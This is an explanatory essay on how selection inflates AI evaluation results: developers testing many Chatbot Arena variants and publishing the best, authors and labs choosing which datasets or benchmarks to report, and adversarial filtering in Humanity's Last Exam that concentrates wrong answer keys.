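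METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Researchers randomly gave them either a newer AI model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason developers had given for staying away. But the pilot measures only the gain from the older model to the newer one, on a single task chosen by the researchers.

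## Developers who test many model variants and publish the best score

The programmers in METR's experiments chose their tasks before anyone had measured the results, but developers who use Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, can choose which variant of a model to release after seeing the scores. They can enter several unreleased variants under code names, learn privately how each one scored, and release the best. The leaderboard then lists the released variant, and readers don't find out how many others the developer tried.

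Researchers from several universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The operator, formerly known as LMSYS and LMArena, is now called Arena.

### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins depends partly on which opponents it faced. Arena allows for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a score such that

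probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

Arena uses the scores that best fit all the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against its rival, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

Each score is partly luck because the number of votes is limited. Suppose a model faces equally good opponents whose scores are already known. Over 3,000 votes, its share of wins has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. When opponents are evenly matched, one point of score corresponds to 0.144 percentage points of wins, so the standard error of the score is 0.91 / 0.144, or about 6.3 points. With 1,000 votes, it is about 11 points.

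### Unreleased models on the leaderboard

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million votes with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. This data left out unreleased models. To find them, the researchers ran a script on the leaderboard's site between January and March 2025 that asked models to identify themselves and collected 5,864 pairs of answers.

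The researchers attributed 27 of the unreleased models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, based on the models' answers about who made them. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models, and its total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for questions about images was included. The researchers found no models from academic laboratories.

Models can misreport who made them. For example, some of the operator's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers also couldn't see the unreleased models' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained or whether all 27 were candidates for the same release. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest.

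### How far the best score overshoots

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If the errors in their scores are independent and have the same distribution F, the highest error is at most x with probability F(x)^N, as with the exam candidate who picks the best of several questions.

For ten variants and normal errors, the highest error is equally likely to fall above or below the point where F(x)^10 = 0.5. There F(x) is 0.933, which puts x at 1.50 standard errors. The average is slightly higher, because the highest error is occasionally very large. To find it, we can use the fact that a quantity's average rises by the area between its old and new cumulative curves:

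expected excess = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

This area is positive whenever luck affects the scores and N is at least 2. For normal errors, it is 1.54 standard errors when N is 10 and 2.00 when N is 27. The table gives these values in leaderboard points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
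| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Thirteen points is a small difference in quality, about the same as winning 52% of votes, but it can decide who ranks higher. If two developers have equally good models, and one tests 27 copies while the other tests one, each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The first developer therefore ranks higher 27 times in 28.

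The usual margin of error gives little protection when a developer publishes only the best of many scores. A 95% interval around a single score contains the true value 95% of the time, but an interval around the best of 27 scores does so only about half the time (0.975^27), because it misses the true value whenever the highest error exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

A reader who knew that the developer had tested 27 identical copies could subtract the 13 points. The leaderboard doesn't show how many the developer tested, so the reader is in the same position as when a researcher doesn't report how many trials they ran.

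### A better model with an inflated score

Developers usually test variants that differ, for example in their training data, so the variant with the highest score tends to be a better model as well as a luckier one.

Suppose the variants' true scores and the measurement errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations s and e. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the best of 27 variants scores about 2.00 standard deviations above the average. A share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead reflects a higher true score, and the rest comes from measurement error.

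With 3,000 votes each, e is 6.3. If s is 20, the winner measures about 42 points above the average variant, of which 38 are real and 4 are luck. If s is 5, the lead is about 16 points, of which 6 are real and 10 are luck. The published score is more accurate when the real differences between variants are larger, because luck is less likely to decide which variant wins.

In one simulation, Singh and colleagues invented a family of variants with an average score of 1200, simulated votes, and recorded the highest score. Testing 20 variants raised it by about 50 points. (A summary line in the revised paper still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which doesn't match.) The best of 20 lies 1.87 standard deviations above average, so a 50-point gain implies that the measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the measurement error was 6.3 points, luck accounts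 for about 3 of the 50 points. The other 47 come from the differences the researchers assumed between variants.

In another simulation, a developer whose variants were worse on average overtook a rival who submitted a single model. This is unfair if the rival could also have tested several variants but didn't know it was allowed. The ranking could still be right, though, because the first developer's best variant may really be better than the rival's model.

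Singh and colleagues also submitted real models in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operator that the copies were identical. These scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The identical copies each had a margin of error of around 21 points. If these were the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result shows that luck can move a model several places, but one pair isn't enough to estimate the average gain. The 38-point gap between the different variants is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

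A real gain on the leaderboard may not be a gain elsewhere. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered turned out to differ from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". More votes on the customised version would have measured its popularity more precisely, but the public would have learned little from them about the model they could use.

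### Testing the winner again

Scoring the winning variant on new votes removes the part of its score that is due to luck and keeps the real improvement. The errors in the new votes did not affect which variant was chosen, so they are as likely to lower its score as to raise it.

The excess disappears faster if the operator discards the old votes than if it pools them with new ones. Suppose the best of 27 identical variants starts with 3,000 votes and an expected excess of 13 points, then receives 2,000 fresh votes after its release. If the operator discards the old votes, the expected excess falls to zero at once, although the standard error rises from 6.3 to 7.8 points. If the operator pools all 5,000 votes, three-fifths of the excess remains, or about 8 points. With pooling, reducing the excess to a tenth of its original size would take 27,000 fresh votes.

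The fresh test is also unbiased only if nobody uses its results to choose which score to publish. A developer who hid a disappointing second score and retested with another variant would reintroduce the selection bias.

### Choosing on a fixed test set

The same thing happens when a researcher tries several models on a *test set*, data kept out of training to measure performance, and reports the best result. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect on 2,047 datasets where the task was to sort cases into two classes. The metric was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

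Roth prepared 19 model configurations for each dataset, such as random forests with different settings. One procedure picked the best of k configurations by their scores on the test set. The other picked a configuration at random and scored it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. With k = 10, the score from choosing on the test set was 0.040 higher on average, and it was higher on 92% of datasets. With all 19 configurations, the difference was 0.044.

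These figures reflect both luck and real differences, because the configuration with the best score is usually better than a random one. They also depend on how Roth made the comparison. With k = 1 there is no selection, yet the test-set score was 0.021 lower than the comparison score, so the two procedures must also differ in some other way.

To separate luck from quality more clearly, Roth repeated the selection on subsets of different sizes and also picked the best of ten random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random steps in training. Models that differ only in their seed are about equally good. On subsets of 50 cases, the best of ten seeds beat the average by 0.137, and choosing among configurations added 0.115. On subsets of 10,000 cases, drawn from a smaller group of large datasets, the gain from seeds fell to 0.005, while the gain from configurations was still 0.039.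 More data removed most of the luck and left the real differences, and more votes would do the same on the leaderboard.

The excess can also be much smaller than a simple formula predicts. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied their own AutoML system, Orcetra, which searches for a good model for a dataset. Orcetra scored dozens of candidates on the test set and reported the best, while two competing systems used the test set only once. Orcetra won 57.1% of comparisons over 513 datasets. Zhang and Zhao then repeated a subset of the comparisons, choosing the model on separate validation data and giving every system the same computing resources. On that subset, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%.

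Only 4.8 percentage points of this fall came from choosing on the test set. Most of the rest came from computing time, because Orcetra had often run far past its 60-second limit. Selection raised the reported accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the increase predicted by a common formula, σ√(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates and σ is the standard error. Even this small increase changed the winner in some close comparisons.

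The formula assumes that each candidate's luck is independent, but here every candidate faced the same test cases. Easy cases raised all the scores together, so they had no effect on which candidate won. If the candidates' errors have correlation r, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), so a correlation of about 0.95 would explain most of the gap. Variants on Chatbot Arena get different visitors and different prompts, so their errors are probably much closer to independent, and the excess shrinks less.

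### Arena's reply

Arena disputed the size of the effect. The first version of the paper had claimed gains of 100 points or more, based on a simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena pointed out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using votes, so the gain depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. In Arena's own simulation, based on real voting data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

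In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulated votes and reduced the estimate to about 50 points for 20 variants. They also calculated an excess of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants using σ√(2 ln N), which is too high for so few variants. The exact multiple in the table above gives 14, so the two sides differ by only a few points on identical variants.

They still disagree about variants that differ. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as selection bias and stress that it never vanishes, however many votes each variant gets. Arena replies that the part of the gain that remains is real improvement, and that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Arena is right about this part, at least in terms of visitors' preferences. But it goes too far in claiming that any non-trivial gain must come from a substantially better model, since an excess of 11 points can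 move a model past several rivals.

Arena objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't show different underlying performance. The researchers' point was that a developer who submits the same model twice can publish the luckier score, even when the margins overlap. They had never claimed that the copies performed differently.

Arena also denied favouring large developers. It said anyone could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This policy wouldn't give developers equal access if some of them didn't know about it. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only in discussions with the operator that began in November 2024, and that Cohere's private tests were part of their study.

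The paper called the policy "unstated". Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and the LMSYS (2024) policy does have a section on them. But Arena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear on that point.

The operator also said that it prevents developers from reporting only their highest score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison objected that this misses the main problem, because a developer can use the private scores to choose which model to release.

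Arena's other objections concerned the paper's separate argument that large developers get more of the voting data, which they can use for training.

### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw it, and to cap how many variants each developer could test privately at once, for example at three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows developers to test multiple variants anonymously, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena gives them the results privately once each variant has enough votes, at least 1,000 and typically more. Developers may also withdraw a variant during the test.

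In its reply, Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* included both numbers. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before its release. The label covers more models than the original promise, but the policy now requires only "enough" fresh votes. The 2,000-vote threshold was already missing from the April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

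Two other rules limit what a developer can do after choosing a variant. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score, so the developer can't hide a bad second result. A developer who wants a score listed before the model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

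Readers still don't learn how many variants a developer tried, and the policy doesn't specify whether votes from before release keep counting once the label comes off. Arena can exclude old votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month. If it counted only votes cast since release for every model tested in advance, the excess from choosing the luckiest variant would disappear without Arena having to reveal the number of variants.

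## Authors who choose which datasets to report

Developers on Chatbot Arena can choose among variants of a model after seeing their scores, and an author with only one method to promote can get a similar effect by choosing among tests. Researchers who introduce a new method usually compare it with older ones on several datasets, then decide which datasets to report. A survey in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* found that papers introducing new methods often reported them to be better than existing ones, but never worse. This may be partly because few researchers try to publish a method that does worse.

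### How many models can come first

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much freedom the choice of datasets gives an author. A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as monthly tourist arrivals. The researchers took 13 forecasting models (seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks) and 13 datasets commonly used in the field's papers. They measured error by dividing the gap between the forecast and the true value by the average of the two, so a forecast of 110 when the true value is 90 has an error of 20%.

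1. They ranked the models on the full collection of datasets.
2. They took subsets of a given size and ranked the models again on each subset.
3. For each model, they looked for the subsets on which it ranked highest.
4. They repeated this with larger subsets.

Most studies report four datasets. By choosing which four to report, an author could put any one of six models (46% of the 13) in first place. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of datasets an author has to report.

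| Datasets reported | Possible selections from 13 | Models that could come first | Models that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 715 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,716 | about 4 | 10 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The "about 4" is inferred from the paper's statement that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. (The paper's text counts 13 datasets but its table lists 14, which would allow 1,001 selections of four.)

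An author who reports six datasets has more combinations to choose from than one who reports three, but fewer models can come first, because a weak model does well on only a few datasets. TCN, for example, a neural network that ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset, could still come first with six. ETS, a classical method, varied much less and had one of the two best median ranks.

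These figures show what authors could do, not what they have done. They also assume that an author must include all 12 rivals. An author who could also drop inconvenient rivals would have more freedom.

### A poor method that wins on twenty datasets

A method that makes no sense can look good on the right datasets. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, using the public archive they maintain, which then held 85 datasets for testing programs that classify time series. A standard baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training data. It measures similarity by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding points in the two series. The researchers' "novel" method, FQT, did the same after discarding the first quarter of every series.

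They wrote a mock report on 20 of the datasets, and FQT had the lower error rate on all 20. On one of them, the error rate fell from 14.8% to 8.0%. Every number was real, and both methods used the same training and test data. A reader who assumed the 20 datasets were a random sample would calculate that, if the two methods were equally good, FQT would do better on all 20 only about once in a million times (0.5^20).

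FQT cut the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the 85 datasets. The mock report included those 19 and one more, which showed a gain of 0.8 points. The losses were generally larger than the gains, and accuracy fell by 23 points on one dataset of medical images. A random draw of 20 datasets would have included four or five of the 19 clear wins on average. To pick the 20 most favorable datasets, an author only has to sort all 85 by result and keep the top 20.

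### What a list of datasets leaves out

A list of datasets doesn't show why the authors chose them, or whether they had already seen the results. Dau and colleagues quote papers that used 22 or 48 datasets from the archive without giving a reason. They point out that an outsider can't tell whether accuracy influenced the choice. Since it may not have, they don't accuse those authors of anything.

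Suppose two papers publish identical tables in which a new method beats an old one on 8 of 10 datasets. One author had a slow method and picked the ten smallest datasets available before running anything. That method probably does work well on small datasets, but nobody knows how it performs on large ones. The other author's method is no better than the old one. It won on 20 of the 40 datasets tested, and the author published eight of the wins along with two losses to look honest.

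Even sensible rules for including datasets can change which method ranks first. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. The reanalysis used either all 18 datasets or only those on one side of the median for some characteristic, such as the number of patients, which gave nine options. Combined with two performance measures, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of aggregating, these options gave 288 analyses. Eight methods ranked first in at least one analysis, and another four ranked second at best. The remaining method, which does not use differences between patients, ranked third at best.

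Only someone who meant to cheat would try all 288 analyses, so the researchers also simulated an author who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps. This brought 11 of the 13 methods to within one place of their best possible rank, in most cases after one or two changes. The choice of datasets and performance measure mattered most. Each change might be easy to defend on its own, and the author might not notice the bias.

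### What AI laboratories put in their announcements

AI laboratories have the same freedom when they announce a model. According to *GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a daily test of language models, providers can report the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out weaker results.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39%) for only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, appeared in 47% of the releases, and the tenth most popular in only about a quarter. Someone comparing two new models will therefore often find few benchmarks in common. Developers had helped create 36 of the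 benchmarks they used to test their own models.

This doesn't prove that developers hid bad results. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues also excluded model cards, the more technical documents that accompany a release, where developers may report more scores. Nor can anyone tell from a count of published scores which tests a laboratory ran but didn't report.

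Broader collections have large gaps too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks from announcements, technical reports, model cards and leaderboards, but found only 7.6% of the possible scores. Readers can rarely check the available scores against another source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs in a collection covering 5,816 models had results from only one party.

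Developers also choose which rivals to show and where to get the rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In eight of them, the developers reran the rival models under a single setup, and in 22 they copied at least some scores from other reports. Developers who copy scores may have an innocent reason to omit a benchmark, because a rival's developer may never have published a score on it. A table restricted to benchmarks that the rivals chose to report may even favour the rivals.

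The published numbers can be accurate. The research group Epoch AI compared laboratories' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own measurements. It measured 87% for Grok 4, compared with a reported 87.5%, and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with a reported 69.8%. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But checking a published score doesn't reveal whether the laboratory left out other scores.

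*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for selective reporting in benchmark scores and found little sign of it. The researchers estimated each model's general ability twice, once from benchmarks that at least one of eight large laboratories had publicly reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. If laboratories favour benchmarks that make their models look better, the first estimate should be higher. It was higher by 0.12 units, less than three months of progress at the rate the researchers measured for leading models. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large (p-values from 0.1 to 0.37).

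This is good evidence against a large bias that all laboratories share, but weaker evidence against each laboratory favouring its own strengths. A benchmark counted as reported for every model if any laboratory had reported it once. If one laboratory publishes only coding tests and another only image tests, both sets go into the same group, and much of each laboratory's advantage cancels out. The analysis also used only 19 benchmarks, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

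### The case for leaving benchmarks out

Laboratories have good reasons not to run every benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and that some announcements already include 40 or more benchmarks. Many benchmarks also measure much the same thing. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, they could predict the rest of its published scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

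A short list of benchmarks can give a fair picture of a model if nobody chooses them for their results. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 benchmarks, and each score differs from its prediction by an independent, normally distributed amount with a median size of 3.9 points, or a standard deviation of about 5.8. Five benchmarks chosen in advance will match their predictions on average. The five that most exceed their predictions will do so by about 9 points on average, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

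These deviations can reflect real strengths. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their general ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Leaving GeoBench out of the announcement doesn't hurt a customer who only needs a coding model, but it misleads someone who reads the announcement as evidence of general ability.

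Some benchmarks are also faulty, but laboratories don't consistently avoid them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of expert knowledge, had answers that published research contradicted. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in release announcements came after this criticism. A laboratory that drops one benchmark because of its errors, but keeps a similarly flawed one where its model scored better, is still choosing benchmarks by their results.

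Cost can also lead researchers to run only part of a benchmark. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) uses the term "silent subsetting" for cases where researchers do this without saying so or explaining how they chose the part.

### Fixed suites, full tables and reasons stated in advance

If everyone reports results on the same fixed list of datasets, readers can easily spot a missing result and work out how much it might change the conclusion. But researchers who promise to use the whole list don't always do so. Between about 2006 and 2011, researchers who wanted access to the UCR archive had to pledge informally to test on every dataset in it. Some tested on only a few anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't cite the archive, to avoid attention.

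A fixed suite also lets its builder choose the datasets. Dau and colleagues admit that their archive reflects the interests and hobbies of the people who run it, including insects, arrowheads and stars. In AI, suites also go out of date quickly. About 72% of the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025 were no more than three years old.

A statistical rule can make the choice of benchmarks less personal. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses earlier models' scores to estimate how closely each pair of benchmarks is correlated. The recommended rule builds a list one benchmark at a time, adding whichever does most to give every benchmark a close substitute on the list. Because the rule uses only earlier models' scores, the developer of a new model can't tailor the list to that model's results. Smola found that the selections also worked well for models released later. However,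 a list that predicts most scores well can still miss an unusual weakness, so a safety test, for example, may deserve a place even if it doesn't help predict other scores.

Authors who test on many datasets can publish all the results. Dau and colleagues argue that lack of space is no excuse, because one scatter plot can summarise any number of datasets and the details can go online. In an AI announcement, a full table would also let readers distinguish benchmarks the laboratory never ran from those it ran but might otherwise have left out.

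*Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* recommends that authors who can't use every dataset define criteria for including datasets, apply the methods and report all the results. The criteria should match the intended use. If most datasets in a field are small, for instance, a comparison on large ones may mislead. The best criteria are ones that other people can apply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected the benchmarks it checked for errors from the benchmark tables in five recent release reports, keeping every benchmark that at least two of the reports cited.

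When authors first give their reasons for choosing datasets in the finished paper, they may have thought of those reasons after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current model reports, and cites a checklist that asks evaluators to register their analysis in advance. Registration offers less protection here than in a clinical trial, where the patients' results don't exist yet. Most benchmarks are already public, so an author can run them all, see which scores look good, and then register a plan. Laboratories could make this harder by committing to a list of benchmarks before they finish training the model. If they later discover that a benchmark is faulty, they can still publish the score and explain the fault next to it.

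## Benchmarks that keep only the questions AI models fail

Benchmark builders choose the questions before AI laboratories choose which benchmarks to report. Some builders use *adversarial filtering*, which means testing each proposed question on existing AI models and keeping only those the models get wrong. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in early 2025.

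### How a question got into Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). A $500,000 prize pool and the chance to become a co-author of the paper helped to attract them.

1. The contributor entered a question, an answer key and a worked solution. The key was either a short exact answer or one of at least five options.
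2. Software put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview tried it too. GPT-4o then compared every response with the key.
3. A question with an exact answer went forward only if all the models got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could get it right.
4. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored the question and suggested improvements.
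5. The organisers and a group of trained reviewers picked the final set from the questions that had scored well.

The exception for multiple-choice questions allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess at random among five options, all six will be wrong only 26% of the time, so a rule requiring every model to fail would throw out most of the questions that the models can't answer. Allowing one correct guess raises the share of these questions kept to 66%.

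Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers then checked that each question was original, precise and difficult, with a single correct answer. They didn't have to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes.

### What a low score means

Every model did badly on the finished exam.

| Model | Used in the filter? | Score at release |
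|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (questions without images) |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% (questions without images) |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are "partially by design". Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, had already explained why scores on such tests are very weak evidence of ability. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. A model that can answer 99% of a million questions still fails 10,000 of them, enough to fill Humanity's Last Exam four times. That model and one that can answer only half of the million would both score zero on tests built from their own failures.

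Bowman adds that models similar to the one used for filtering should do badly too, whatever their ability. The same method could even produce a test on which a careful person scores zero, because the official answer in many language tasks is a majority opinion that a careful person will sometimes disagree with.

The models used in the filter scored slightly above zero partly because a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. If o1 gets a question right half the time, it has an even chance of missing that question during filtering. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

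An evaluator who takes these scores as a measure of ability will underrate the models and may reject one that could do the job. In a press release, Texas A&M University (2026) wrote that current AI systems "consistently fail" the exam because it is so broad, challenging and rooted in expert knowledge. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives a better explanation: the builders rejected questions AI models could answer. Contributors did need expert knowledge to find questions the models would miss. But the scores would have been about as low if the models had failed 5% of all expert-level questions instead of 80%.

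Phan and colleagues say the results show "a significant gap" between the models and human experts. There may well have been a gap in early 2025, but the filtered scores can't show how large it was.

### How the filter collects wrong answer keys

A filter can't separate questions that are too hard for the models from questions with a wrong answer key, because in both cases the models' answers don't match the key. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong key. The models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly, and they happen to match a wrong key 2% of the time.

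1. Of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 and keeps 190.
2. Of the 50 questions with a wrong key, it removes one and keeps 49.
3. The benchmark now has 239 questions, and 49 of them, or about 20%, have a wrong key.

If w is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, a the share of sound questions the models answer correctly, and m the share of wrong keys they match, then

share of wrong keys after filtering = w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

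Better filter models make the problem worse because they remove more of the sound questions but still keep nearly all the faulty ones. In the table, w stays at 5% and m at 2%.

| Sound questions the filter models answer correctly | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

These rates are invented, but the 24% in the first example is not far from the rate for Humanity's Last Exam, where the models failed the question in about 19% of attempts. Nobody knows how many of the submitted answer keys were wrong.

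Reviewers can lower the share of wrong answer keys by finding and removing the faulty questions. In the example, they would have to catch 39 of the 49 wrong keys, without discarding any sound questions, to bring the share back down to 5%. They are unlikely to catch that many if they spend five minutes on each question, because the questions are meant to be difficult for experts.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty question that got through. It concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another decides how much of the draft to accept. The question asked what share the second model would accept if the two models were identical. The correct answer is all of it, but the answer key had less than all, because the contributor had confused a property of the method with small numerical differences between the computing routines that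 run the models. A model that understood the method would therefore have its correct answer marked wrong.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency in a controlled experiment, reported in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered two existing datasets in which five people had labelled each item. The stronger the model they used as a filter, the less the labellers had agreed about the remaining items. The researchers couldn't tell whether these items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

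### Why the audits disagree

After the FutureHouse audit, the benchmark's own team ran checks, and so did Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba.

| Check | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, without images | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 300 from all subjects | Experts still disagree after the author replies | 15.4% |
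| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts still disagree after the author replies | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, without images | The question or answer needed correcting | about 26% |

Much of the difference between 29% and 18% comes from how many experts must dispute a question before it counts. Phan and colleagues found that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. When they counted every question that at least one expert disputed, their figure rose to 25%, and they say this rule is close to the one FutureHouse used.

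The remaining difference could come from the evidence each check used. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific literature, compared the answers with published research. Some contributors had based questions on their own unpublished experiments, so a conflict with the literature doesn't always mean that the answer key is wrong. But the team's procedure let authors defend their own questions, which they have an obvious reason to do. The 15.4% also comes from a second round of checking, after the team had removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault found in the first. With a sample of 300, the sampling error on that figure is about 4 percentage points either way.

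Zhai and colleagues examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, and several AI models each attempted the question eight times. In-house experts then approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version. They repaired 1,143 questions this way and couldn't resolve the other 689.

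The 73% includes many repairs that affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The 26% in the table is an estimate from the scores Zhai and colleagues published. Correcting the questions and answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 38 percentage points on the corrected questions and by 10 points on the whole test, so the corrected questions must make up about 26% of the test. Some of them had only a formatting error that obscured the meaning, but in each of the five subjects where the team made repairs, most of the faulty answers were wrong, not just badly formatted.

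| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Corrected questions only, original | Corrected questions only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The order of the models on the whole test didn't change, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the corrected questions.

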